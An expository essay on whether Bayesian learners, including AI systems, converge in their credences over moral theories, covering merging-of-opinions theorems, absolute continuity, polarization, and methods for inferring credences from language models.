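# Whether Learned Credences over Moral Theories Converge across Priors and Teachers

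## Credences over moral theories and what it means for them to converge

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about right and wrong that remains even for someone who knows all the relevant facts. A person may know exactly how a farm treats its pigs and still be unsure whether eating pork is wrong. One way to model this is to treat it like uncertainty about the weather, with the learner assigning degrees of belief to rival moral theories and revising them as evidence comes in. Because learners start with different degrees of belief and learn from different sources, it is an open question whether their beliefs would converge, and whether convergence would be a sign that they had found the truth.

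Suppose two AI systems, A and B, read the same collection of moral cases. At the end, A has a degree of belief of 0.33 in utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. It gives the remaining 0.67 to a duty-based theory, on which some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. B ends with 0.08 and 0.92. The results may differ because A and B started from different degrees of belief, drew different lessons from the same case, or were told which acts were wrong by different people. One of them may also have considered, at some point, a theory that the other never did.

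### One update by Bayes' rule

A moral theory is a general account of which acts are right or wrong and why. A verdict is a judgement that a particular act is required, permitted or forbidden. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability, so a learner's credences in a complete list of rival theories add up to 1. The learner's credences before it takes in some evidence are its prior, and those afterwards are its posterior. The likelihood of the evidence under a theory is how probable that evidence would be if the theory were true. Bayes' rule connects these quantities:

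posterior credence in a theory = (prior × likelihood under that theory) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all the theories)

Suppose the evidence is one person's answer to a well-known case. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. The person judges that pushing him would be wrong. Simple utilitarianism implies the opposite, but people make mistakes, so a person could still give this answer if utilitarianism were true. Suppose the answer has a likelihood of 0.3 under utilitarianism and 0.9 under the duty-based theory.

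A starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so A's posterior is 0.18 ÷ 0.54 = 0.33. B starts at 0.2, which gives products of 0.06 and 0.72 and a posterior of 0.08. These are the credences from the opening example, and they differ only because A and B started with different priors.

Each system multiplies its odds on utilitarianism (credence for, divided by credence against) by the likelihood ratio, here 0.3 ÷ 0.9 or one third. A's odds fall from 3:2 to 1:2 and B's from 1:4 to 1:12. A's odds are six times B's both before and after the update, and no amount of shared evidence will change that factor if both systems use the same likelihoods. Convergence means that the gap between the learners' credences in every theory shrinks towards zero as evidence accumulates. This can happen even though the ratio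 of their odds stays fixed, because both sets of odds can approach zero. After six such judgements, each independent of the others given the true theory, A's credence in utilitarianism is about 0.002 and B's about 0.0003. If the next six judgements favour utilitarianism just as strongly, both systems return to their original credences and the original gap reappears. Theorems on the merging of opinions give the conditions under which shared evidence produces convergence.

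Different likelihoods could have produced the same final figures. If both systems had started at 0.6, and B had put the likelihood under utilitarianism at 0.05 instead of 0.3, B would still have finished at 0.08. We therefore cannot tell from the posteriors alone whether the learners differed in their priors or in their likelihoods. The difference matters because if B regards people's reluctance to push as a reflex they would show whichever theory were true, its likelihood ratio is 1, and no number of such judgements will change its credence. Whether anything settles what these likelihoods ought to be is disputed.

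### What can count as moral evidence

A and B observed that somebody judged pushing the man to be wrong, not that it is wrong. Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, a doctoral thesis on the theory of credence, uses this distinction to fit moral learning into Bayesian form. Another person's report is an observable event, and it supports a moral claim for any learner who thinks the report is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. A learner's own reactions can also be evidence. Guilt about an action supports the claim that it was wrong if the learner thinks guilt tracks wrongness and finds the feeling at least slightly surprising. A learner who thinks guilt exists only to keep people obedient should not treat it as evidence of wrongness.

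Vallinder also considers whether moral theories can have a track record, as scientific theories do. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham argued for equal rights for women and for decriminalising homosexual acts, against the prevailing opinion of his time. Immanuel Kant, the most famous defender of a duty-based theory, condemned homosexuality and held that killing children born out of wedlock was permissible. A learner that treats present-day opinion as data can count this contrast as evidence for utilitarianism. Vallinder offers it only as an illustration, since the difference may come from the two men's temperaments and a fuller survey might find that Bentham also held views now widely rejected. The result also depends heavily on who supplies the data, since a learner trained on the opinions of 1790 would have counted the same contrast in favour of Kant's theory.

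A learner's teacher, in the broad sense used here, is whatever supplies its moral evidence, such as people who label cases, a body of text, a set of written principles or another AI system. Two systems from rival companies share a teacher if both learned from the same web pages, even if no person instructed either of them.

Arguments and thought experiments are harder to accommodate. In a 1971 article, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up connected to an unconscious violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. Vallinder points out that before encountering the case, a reader had no credence about what morality requires in it, so there was no prior for Bayes' rule to revise. He treats this as growth in awareness, meaning that the set of possibilities gets larger. Under one proposed rule for such changes, reverse Bayesianism, the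 learner keeps the ratios between its old credences unchanged. The rule doesn't specify how much credence to give the new possibility. Two learners who both split their credence evenly between utilitarianism and the duty-based theory could therefore follow the rule and still disagree after discovering a third theory, if one gave it 0.1 and the other 0.5.

### Whether moral uncertainty is a matter of probability

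All of this applies only if degrees of moral belief should obey the rules of probability. Philosophers have standard arguments that ordinary degrees of belief should, and Vallinder examines how well each one carries over to morality. The example here will be a learner that breaks these rules by believing both utilitarianism and its denial to degree 0.6.

According to the Dutch-book argument, a learner with credence 0.6 that utilitarianism is true and 0.6 that it is false should regard 60p as a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if it is true, and also for a bet that pays £1 if it is false. Buying both costs £1.20 and returns £1 whatever the truth, so the learner is certain to lose 20p. The argument is supposed to cover beliefs that nobody could settle a bet on, such as how fast the universe will be expanding after all intelligent life has died out, so it can cover beliefs about moral theories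 even though nobody could settle those bets either. A more serious difficulty is that the value of money may itself depend on which moral theory is true. Vallinder's reply, adapted from the philosopher David Christensen, is to imagine an agent who cares only about money. The certain loss exposes a fault in that agent's beliefs, and an agent with the same beliefs but other concerns would have the same fault. This reply assumes that one can rationally evaluate bets in ways that conflict with one's own moral convictions, and Vallinder concedes that anyone who rejects this assumption will find the argument weaker.

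Accuracy arguments use a learner's error instead of money. The error is the sum of the squared differences between each degree of belief and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). The learner who breaks the probability rules has an error of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever theory is true. A learner with 0.5 and 0.5 has an error of 0.50 either way, so it is certain to do better. But many philosophers hold that if utilitarianism is true, it is true in every possible world. Complete certainty in it would then be the most accurate attitude in every possible world, and by this argument, anyone with any doubt would be at fault. Vallinder avoids this problem by comparing degrees of belief across every interpretation of the claims instead of every possible world, so that cases where a rival theory is true still count. He concludes that, with this change, someone who accepts the accuracy argument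 for ordinary beliefs should accept it for moral ones.

Representation theorems give the weakest account of credences over moral theories, although committed defenders of probabilistic belief tend to take them most seriously. In their usual form, they show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if maximising expected value relative to some set of probabilities. But preferences are a poor guide to moral belief, since a person can prefer spending £20 on dinner while thinking it better to give the money away. Replacing preferences with judgements about what is morally better helps, but the theorem then implies that one can always compare the sizes of value differences across theories. Kant ranked murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help a stranger, but it makes little sense to ask him which gap is larger, let alone how either compares with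 a gap in a utilitarian's ranking.

Another family of theorems starts from judgements that one claim is at least as likely as another, which avoids comparisons of value. These theorems require the learner to have, or be able to form consistently, an opinion about every pair of claims. Vallinder doubts that moral evidence is rich enough to justify this requirement. Nobody will ever know the exchange rate between well-being and equality as exactly as physicists know Planck's constant, to ten significant figures. In his view, these theorems best support a set of probability functions instead of a single one. A range of credences would then have to converge, and two learners' ranges could overlap without ever becoming the same.

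All of these conclusions assume cognitivism, the view that moral statements express beliefs that can be true or false. If "stealing is wrong" only expresses disapproval of stealing, it is unclear what a credence of 0.7 in it would be. The philosopher Michael Smith developed this into an objection to non-cognitivism, the rival view. People can be equally sure that lying to a friend for gain is wrong and that murder is wrong, while thinking murder much worse. Strength of disapproval is a single quantity, so it cannot represent both how sure they are and how wrong they think each act is. *Reasoning with comparative moral judgements* goes further, arguing that only a version of cognitivism in which moral beliefs come in degrees can make sense of reasoning about which of two acts is better. Non-cognitivists have proposed more complex attitudes to account for these features of moral judgement.

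*Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism* (Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril, 2024) tested whether people's moral confidence behaves like probability, using 355 participants. One group rated how strongly they believed various outcomes would happen, another how much they wanted them, and a third how appropriate it would be to act in various ways. Each dilemma had two incompatible answers (a country admits refugees or sends them back), and each participant rated only one of them, from 0 to 100. If the ratings are probabilistic, the average ratings for the two answers should add up to 100. The sums differed from 100 by an average of 7.04 points for beliefs, 10.75 for moral judgements and 16.62 for desires. The moral judgements differed significantly from the desires but not from the beliefs, though a direct test of whether they resembled beliefs was inconclusive. Because nobody rated both answers,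 the figures measure coherence across the group, not within any one person. Ratings of how appropriate an act is may also reflect strength of approval as well as confidence.

### Agreement on verdicts, on theories and on reasons

Vallinder borrows a formal account of moral theories from Franz Dietrich and Christian List that helps separate several things people mean by moral agreement. On this account, a theory specifies which properties of an act matter in a given situation and ranks combinations of those properties. It permits the acts whose combinations rank at least as high as that of every alternative. A theory's reasons determine its verdicts, but theories with very different reasons can have the same verdicts.

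Learners agree on verdicts if they give or expect the same judgements about cases. They agree on theories if they hold the same credences in them. They agree on reasons if they take the same features of an act to make it right or wrong.

Suppose one learner has a credence of 0.9 in utilitarianism and 0.1 in the duty-based theory, and another has the reverse. Both judge a case in which someone lies to a friend to get money. Suppose also that each theory, given the usual facts about such lies, makes it 0.95 probable that the lie is wrong. A learner's credence that the lie is wrong is its credence in utilitarianism times 0.95 plus its credence in the duty-based theory times 0.95, which is 0.95 for both learners and for anyone else who divides all their credence between these two theories. The learners agree exactly on the verdict, even though their credences in the theories are nearly opposite.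 Their reasons also differ, since the first mainly objects to what the friend loses and the second to the deception itself.

Agreement on verdicts can be fragile. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) describes a program that derives the verdicts of several moral theories on lies and other utterances, and reports that minimal changes to a case's parameters make theories that had agreed give different verdicts. Agreement on theories is more robust, because learners who agree on theories also agree on verdicts, so long as they agree about the facts and about what each theory implies. Learners can share a list of relevant reasons without agreeing on theories. For example, two learners may both hold that only well-being and honesty matter but weigh them differently.

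### Explicit and implicit credences in AI systems

Some AI systems store their credences in named moral theories as numbers that anyone can inspect. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes a firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a scarce stock of insulin in another. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty-based theory. It has little time or computing power, so its forecast of how many lives the insulin would save is unreliable. The designers therefore give utilitarianism a reliability score of 0.1 for the insulin room, while the duty-based theory has a score of 1. Multiplying each credence by its theory's score, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for the duty-based theory. For the patient's room, the credences stay at 0.6 and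 0.4.

The arithmetic looks like Bayes' rule, but the robot has learned nothing about whether utilitarianism is true. The factor of 0.1 measures how far the robot should trust its own calculation, which is why the "credence" can differ from one room to the next. Szabo and Modgil mainly use the starting figures to represent the share of a population that favours each theory, so those are not quite beliefs either. Two such robots could display different numbers with no moral disagreement between them. Other designs do not use credences. For example, the planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks moral theories by priority, with ties allowed.

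A language model has no such table of numbers, so an observer has to infer its credences, if it has any, from the text it produces. The simplest method is to ask. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to place themselves among several ethical frameworks, sometimes by ranking them or dividing up percentages, and it treats each answer as part of a pattern of responses, not as a lasting belief. That caution is sensible, because *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could not report credences that satisfied the basic axioms of probability. However, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models come closer to Bayes' rule when they revise their credences. A prompt can also supply the numbers an observer is trying to find. One prompt in *Where Paths Split* (2026)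 tells the model what percentage weight to give each of two theories and not to mention the weights in its answer.

Inferring a model's view from its prose is no easier. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), the model several times presented the utilitarian conclusion as a common argument and then added that the decision depends on one's values, and the study did not count those answers as endorsements. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) obtained firmer data by putting the same scenario to a model many times and measuring how much its verdicts varied. Where verdicts varied more, small changes were also more likely to flip them, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49 depending on the model. However, this measures uncertainty about verdicts, and a model could be steady on every verdict while its credence was evenly split among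 the underlying theories.

Researchers can also train a small classifier to estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly the model supports a claim. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the resulting probabilities were seldom exactly coherent but usually needed only modest adjustment to become so. It presents the probabilities as estimates, not as direct observations of a unique set of credences.

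The most developed approach tests whether one number can account for many different outputs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks a model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, and checks whether the two are consistent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, collected 16 kinds of output on each of 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. They inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the outputs and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, and the probabilities the models stated outright were fairly good measures of the inferred belief.

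Unlike the truth of utilitarianism, the answers in all three domains can be checked. But the method tests whether a model's outputs fit with one another, not whether they are correct, so it could in principle extend to moral theories. It would be harder to apply, because a single moral choice may reflect credences in several theories as well as the model's instructions. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's inferred beliefs shift appreciably while it reasons through a problem. Two models might therefore agree in their credences before they deliberate and disagree by the time they answer.

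## Theorems on when shared evidence overcomes different starting beliefs

The theorems on when shared evidence produces convergence cover any learner that uses Bayes' rule. They are not specific to morality, so their value here depends on whether moral learners meet their conditions.

### Savage's result for a finite list of hypotheses

In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage considers a learner with a finite list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. The learner makes a long series of observations that, given the true hypothesis, are independent and all follow the same probabilities. Savage proves that the learner's credence in the true hypothesis will almost certainly get as close to 1 as anyone likes, unless the learner gave that hypothesis a prior of zero or a rival gives every observation the same probability, so that the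 evidence cannot separate the two.

Savage's proof uses the likelihood ratio between the true hypothesis and a rival. The ratio for all the evidence is the product of the ratios for each observation, so its logarithm is a sum. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent terms approaches its expected value, which Savage shows is positive whenever the two hypotheses make different predictions. The sum therefore grows without limit and eventually outweighs any nonzero starting odds. The expected value, now called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the rival predicts data that the true hypothesis generates.

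For example, suppose a survey describes a series of white lies, each to a different person. If the duty-based theory is true, each person condemns the lie with probability 0.7, and if utilitarianism is true, with probability 0.5. Suppose also that the duty-based theory is in fact true. One learner, the doubter, starts with odds of 1 to 9 on it (a credence of 0.1), and another, the supporter, starts with odds of 9 to 1 (a credence of 0.9). The expected gain per case, in natural logarithms, is

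0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.082

Gains are measured in nats, each of which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. To reach odds of 99 to 1, the doubter has to gain ln(99 × 9), or 6.79 nats, which takes about 83 cases. The supporter has to gain ln(99 ÷ 9), or 2.40 nats, which takes about 29. After 29 cases, the supporter has a credence of 0.99 and the doubter only 0.55. By the 83rd case, their credences are within 0.01 of each other.

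These figures assume an average run of verdicts, and luck makes a large difference. After 83 cases there is still about a 9 per cent chance that the doubter finds utilitarianism the more probable theory. The starting odds have only a logarithmic effect, so a learner that started at a million to one against the duty-based theory would need about 224 cases to reach 99 to 1 in its favour. The similarity of the theories' predictions matters much more. If utilitarianism made condemnation 0.65 probable instead of 0.5, the doubter would need about 1,200 cases.

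### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result about the probabilities that two learners give to everything that might happen in an endless sequence of evidence. It doesn't require independent observations or a finite list of hypotheses.

The total variation distance between two learners is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event (strictly, the smallest number that no such gap exceeds). It is 0 if they agree about everything and 1 if one is certain of something the other gives probability zero. The events include the next verdict and facts about the whole sequence, such as the long-run share of people who condemn white lies.

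One learner's beliefs are absolutely continuous with respect to another's if the first learner gives probability zero to everything that the second does. This may hold in only one direction, because the first learner may also rule out things that the second considers possible. The theorem depends on which direction holds.

Suppose two learners see the same growing body of evidence, and the first's beliefs are absolutely continuous with respect to the second's. Then the first learner believes with probability 1 that the total variation distance between their predictions of all the remaining evidence will shrink to zero. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart describe this by saying that the first learner expects to merge with the second. If absolute continuity holds in both directions, both learners expect to merge.

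The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a set of lecture notes for economists, tracks the probability the first learner gave to the evidence so far divided by the probability the second gave to it. Under the second learner's beliefs, the expected value of this ratio after the next observation always equals its present value. A quantity with this property that never falls below zero must converge to a limit. Absolute continuity ensures that the limit is above zero under the first learner's beliefs and that it captures the whole difference between the two sets of beliefs. If the learners still gave very different probabilities to some future event, the ratio would have to move again when they learned whether the event had happened. Since the ratio has settled, their predictions must be close. With the doubter as the first learner and the supporter as the second, the ratio settles at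 1/9 if the duty-based theory is true and at 9 if utilitarianism is.

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, replace this argument with one about bets. Suppose one learner is certain that people condemn white lies with probability 0.5, and another is certain that the probability is 0.7. The first agrees to pay the second £4 whenever someone condemns a lie and to receive £6 whenever someone doesn't. Each expects to win £1 per case on average. If they repeat the bet for ever, each is certain of winning in the long run, so each gives probability zero to an outcome the other is certain of. Miller and Sanchirico show how to construct such a series of bets from any disagreement that keeps recurring at or above some fixed size. Lasting disagreement therefore always violates absolute continuity. They conclude that assuming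 absolute continuity comes close to assuming that the learners will agree.

### Predictions, theories and speed

The theorem is about predictions of future evidence. In the white-lie example, this focus on predictions makes no difference, because the long-run share of condemnations would reveal which theory is true. The total variation distance between the doubter and the supporter therefore equals the gap between their credences in the duty-based theory, which is 0.8 at the start. But if two theories gave the same probability to every verdict anyone will ever hear, as they did for the lie told to a friend for money, learners' predictions could merge while the learners disagreed about the theories forever. Nielsen and Stewart's version of the theorem excludes this case by assuming that the evidence eventually settles every question on which the learners have beliefs. For a moral learner,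 those questions would include which theory is true.

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem also gives no bound on how long agreement takes. QuantEcon simulates two learners watching a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. At first, one expects heads with probability 0.11 and the other with probability 0.89, and both spread some credence over every possible bias. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but the total variation distance between their predictions for the whole future is still 0.23, down from 0.99. In 80 further runs, with the bias drawn each time from the first learner's prior, the average distance was 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. Learners may therefore agree about the next case long before they agree about the whole future.

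The distance need not shrink steadily either. In another of QuantEcon's examples, the first observation raises the expected distance from 0.20 to 0.23 as one learner calculates it and to 0.30 as the other does, and the second observation reduces it to zero. Nielsen and Stewart show that a finite amount of shared evidence can even move two Bayesian learners further apart on the question that interests them.

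### Certainty by the learner's own lights

A learner that gives probability 1 to merging may still be wrong, since that probability is only its own assessment. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this objection to a companion theorem about convergence to the truth, pointing out that it shows only that a Bayesian learner is certain it will converge, not that it will. John Earman, also a philosopher of science, complained that the phrase "almost surely", which means with probability 1, can be "a rug under which some unpleasant facts are swept".

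Such a case arises in the white-lie example if people actually condemn 60.3 per cent of white lies, which neither theory predicts. At that share, the evidence favours neither theory on average. Both learners' odds wander up and down without settling, and the gap between their credences keeps returning close to its original 0.8. The doubter and the supporter both gave this share probability zero. They were certain that the long-run share would be either 70 or 50 per cent, and so were mistakenly certain that their credences would merge.

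Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, asks what it would take to remove the qualification, so that a learner's credences must settle whatever happens. He proves that, for a learner using Bayes' rule, the credence in every proposition settles only if the prior probabilities of the things it learns stay above some fixed positive number. An endless series of informative verdicts violates this condition, because the probability of any exact record of verdicts falls towards zero as the record gets longer, as it does for a sequence of coin tosses. The learner could still settle on a moral theory, but it could not have an unconditional guarantee that all its credences will settle. Nielsen suggests that Bayesians may prefer to give up claims to objectivity altogether.

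### Ruling out the truth

A third learner, the dogmatist, is certain of utilitarianism and so gives the duty-based theory a prior of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies that prior by a likelihood, so the dogmatist's credence in the theory stays at zero whatever people say about white lies. As the supporter's credence in the duty-based theory approaches 1, the distance between the supporter's and the dogmatist's credences approaches its maximum.

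The dogmatist rules out everything the supporter rules out, so the dogmatist's beliefs are absolutely continuous with respect to the supporter's. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, the dogmatist is certain that their beliefs will merge. The supporter, who gives probability 0.9 to a long-run share of 70 per cent, is not certain of this because the dogmatist gives that share probability zero.

Nielsen and Stewart prove a general law for such cases. Any learner's beliefs can be split into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to another learner's beliefs and a part that puts all its probability on something the other learner rules out. They call the weight on the first part the degree of absolute continuity. If the learners share evidence that eventually settles every question, the first learner must give merging a probability equal to this degree and give the rest to polarization,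 in which the total variation distance goes to 1. The supporter's degree with respect to the dogmatist is 0.1, so the supporter gives probability 0.1 to complete agreement in the long run and 0.9 to complete disagreement. Neither learner can coherently expect the distance to settle at an intermediate value such as 0.6.

The proof models the supporter's beliefs as the outcome of a biased coin toss. With probability 0.1, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies to those beliefs. With probability 0.9, the supporter is certain of something to which the dogmatist gives probability zero, and no amount of evidence can change either person's mind about it.

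This law requires only a small departure from absolute continuity. The learners still agree about which finite sequences of verdicts are possible, and they differ only over events that would take infinitely many verdicts to settle. Nielsen and Stewart add that even then, rationality does not require absolute continuity. A requirement not to rule out possibilities would have to specify which ones, because when there are uncountably many, every learner must give some of them probability zero. Absolute continuity also does not measure how close two learners' probabilities are. It allows them to assign 0.99 and 0.01 to the same event, but not 0.000001 and 0.

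### Evidence the learner is unsure about

Bayes' rule assumes that the learner is certain of what it has observed. But a learner reading comments about white lies may be unsure whether one of them is ironic. Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, averages the credences the learner would have under each reading, weighted by how probable each reading is. Suppose the doubter becomes 80 per cent sure that a comment condemns the lie. The doubter's credence in the duty-based theory should rise from 0.1 to 0.135 if the comment does condemn the lie, and fall to 0.063 if it doesn't. The new credence is 0.8 × 0.135 + 0.2 × 0.063, or about 0.12.

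Huttegger's *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (2015) extends Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to evidence that is uncertain but "solid". He finds that merging does not generally hold for "fluid" evidence, so we should expect lasting disagreement between rational learners in many situations. Merging can fail when a learner keeps changing its reading of old evidence. For example, it might decide that a comment was probably ironic, then change its mind again. Nielsen studies a condition that rules this out by requiring that later learning never alter the probabilities already given to earlier evidence. He notes that without this condition, a learner's probabilities can go back and forth indefinitely.

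Uncertain evidence also makes it harder to say when two learners have the same evidence. If they read the same comment, one may become 80 per cent sure that it condemns the lie while the other becomes 50 per cent sure, so the same words have changed their beliefs differently.

### Beliefs drawn at random

Miller and Sanchirico (1997) argue in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* that merging is rare, whereas a defender of the theorems might regard violations of absolute continuity as the rare case. They picture a learner's beliefs as a tree. Before any verdicts, the learner has one probability that the first person will condemn the lie. It has two for the second person, depending on what the first one said, then four for the third, and so on without end. Any choice of these probabilities is coherent. Updating by Bayes' rule only moves the learner to the branch that matches the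 verdicts so far, and does not make the probabilities on one branch resemble those on another.

Suppose that at each point, the probability a learner gives the next observation is either 1/3 or 2/3, chosen by a separate coin toss. Two learners whose beliefs are drawn this way will differ by 1/3 at about half of the points they reach, however long they watch. Miller and Sanchirico prove that lasting disagreement occurs under a wide range of ways of drawing beliefs at random. With probability 1, the two learners have no chance of coming to agree even about the next observation, and each is certain of something that the other rules out.

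How much this result matters depends on whether random drawing is a realistic model of how beliefs form. A learner whose probabilities were set by coin tosses would see no connection between the first hundred verdicts and the next one, so it could not learn from experience in any ordinary sense. In another of Miller and Sanchirico's examples, each person is dogmatically certain of a different exact frequency. They do not claim that real people form beliefs in these ways. They object to treating absolute continuity as a minor technical condition, and they want researchers to replace it with explicit restrictions on beliefs, based on evidence about how people think.

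### The defence from well-chosen priors

Absolute continuity holds under some natural restrictions. If two learners share a finite list of theories, agree on the likelihoods and give every theory on the list some credence, their beliefs are absolutely continuous in both directions, whatever the exact numbers. The same is true of an infinite list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Miller and Sanchirico concede in their 1996 paper that absolute continuity is also reasonable without such a list, when learners treat the observations as independent draws from a process with a fixed, finite number of unknown quantities. In QuantEcon's coin example, the only unknown is the coin's bias. The two learners started with very different opinions, but both spread their credence smoothly over the whole range of biases.

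Miller and Sanchirico reply that most of the convergence comes from agreeing on the list, because there are too many possible processes to list and learners who pick the same countable set already agree about a great deal. Earman has suggested that decisions about which hypotheses get zero credence may help to define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart answer that if a community is defined by giving zero credence to the same hypotheses, one cannot then cite the community as evidence that people agree on which hypotheses get zero credence.

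The reply has some force for moral learners, but it is not decisive. People who have read the same moral philosophy may well consider the same handful of theories, but they are less likely to treat the details in the same way. Suppose one learner gives a credence of 0.1 to a theory on which exactly half of all people will condemn a new kind of act, and spreads the rest evenly over all possible shares of people condemning it. A second learner spreads all its credence evenly over those shares. If the true share is exactly half, the first learner's credence in that theory goes to 1, while the second's stays at zero. They polarize completely by Nielsen and Stewart's measure, yet both end up with a probability close to 0.5 that the next person will condemn the act.

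Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, study a weaker kind of merging that covers only the near future and allows occasional exceptions. They show that it occurs in many cases without absolute continuity, for instance when one learner's beliefs are spread out around the other's. Learners who only need to predict moral judgements could therefore succeed under much weaker conditions than learners who want to agree on which theory is true.

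### What a moral learner would need

For shared evidence to bring learners to the same credences in moral theories, and for those credences to favour the true theory, they would need:

- **The truth among their hypotheses, with a credence above zero.** If none of the theories is true, credence may instead pile up on whichever one predicts the evidence least badly.
- **Theories that predict different evidence.** The evidence must also be of a kind the learners will actually encounter, and small differences in prediction call for very large numbers of cases.
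- **The same likelihoods.** Even slight uncertainty about how evidence relates to the hypotheses can leave a substantial disagreement in the limit, as *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* shows.
- **The same evidence, without end.** For Savage's result and the figures of 83 and 29 cases, the verdicts must also be independent given the true theory, so a thousand people repeating one teacher's opinion would not count as a thousand cases.
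- **Agreement about which endless sequences of evidence are possible.** A shared list of theories and likelihoods, with no zeros, is enough to secure this.
- **Stable readings of past evidence.** A learner that keeps reinterpreting old verdicts may never settle, even if new ones all point the same way.

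## Why learners may disagree about what a moral judgement is evidence for

Shared likelihoods are probably the hardest of these conditions for moral learners to meet. Suppose ten people consider the footbridge case separately, and all ten judge that pushing the man would be wrong. One learner, the truster, thinks a person would make this judgement with probability 0.8 if the duty-based theory were true and 0.3 if utilitarianism were true. Another, the sceptic, accepts the 0.8 but puts the probability under utilitarianism at 0.9. The sceptic reasons that even if utilitarianism were true, sensible parents would teach their children to recoil from killing by hand, because people who recoil do less harm overall. People would then condemn the push even though it was right.

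Each judgement multiplies the truster's odds on the duty-based theory by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.67, and the sceptic's by 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89. If the ten judgements are independent given the true theory, they multiply the truster's odds by about 18,000 and the sceptic's by about 0.31. If both learners start with a credence of 0.5 in that duty-based theory, the truster ends at 0.99995 and the sceptic at 0.24, even though both have applied Bayes' rule correctly.

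### When shared evidence drives two learners apart

Nielsen and Stewart give the exact condition under which shared evidence lowers the lower of two learners' credences in a claim and raises the higher. If both credences start strictly between 0 and 1, this happens if and only if the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the learner who starts lower and above 1 for the learner who starts higher. If the learners start with equal credences, the ratios need only lie on opposite sides of 1. The condition covers any finite body of evidence, since a learner can treat the whole body as one event.

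Whether the learners end up closer together depends on which of them starts with the higher credence. If the sceptic had begun at 0.9 and the truster at 0.5, the same ten judgements would have lowered the sceptic's credence to 0.73 and raised the truster's to 0.99995, narrowing the gap between them.

Two people can assign opposite likelihood ratios to the same evidence because they disagree about something else. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two people agree that a coin is fair but give an unrelated claim credences of 0.1 and 0.9. Both give probability 0.5 to a "match", meaning that the coin lands heads and the claim is true, or that it lands tails and the claim is false. If the coin lands heads, their probabilities for a match become 0.1 and 0.9. If it lands tails, they become 0.9 and 0.1. In ethics, the unrelated claim could be that gut reactions are trustworthy. Two people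 who disagree about that might be equally unsure whether an act is wrong, feel the same revulsion at it, and form opposite opinions.

More evidence may lead the truster and the sceptic to agree again. Both expect 80 per cent of people to condemn the push under the duty-based theory. If that is the long-run share, the sceptic will also become certain of that theory. The people who don't condemn the push persuade the sceptic, who expects them to be twice as common under the duty-based theory (0.2) as under utilitarianism (0.1). But if 90 per cent condemn it, then as judgements accumulate the truster will become certain of the duty-based theory and the sceptic of utilitarianism.

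### Learners who are unsure of the likelihoods

The truster and the sceptic were both certain of their likelihoods, but a learner could instead be unsure exactly how people's judgements depend on the moral truth. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz study such learners in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning*.

Their model has two possible states of the world. Here, the duty-based theory is true in one and utilitarianism is true in the other. Two learners watch the same endless series of signals, each of which is, in this case, one person either condemning an act or not. Given the state, the signals are independent and all have the same probability of being a condemnation, but the learners don't know that probability. For each state, a learner spreads its credence over every possible value of the probability from 0 to 1, which can be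 drawn as a curve whose height shows how much credence lies near each value. The curves may be very low in places, but they never touch zero.

As judgements accumulate, the share of condemnations settles at some figure, and both learners' probabilities for the next condemnation approach it. Neither has ruled out anything that the other thinks possible, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies and their predictions merge. Their credences in the theories follow a different formula:

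final odds on the duty-based theory = prior odds × (height of the learner's duty-based curve at the observed share ÷ height of its utilitarian curve there)

Once the learners know the share, they can learn nothing more from the judgements. But every share is possible under both theories, so knowing it doesn't settle which theory is true. The learners' priors and curves still affect their final odds, and learners who differ in these will never fully agree except by coincidence.

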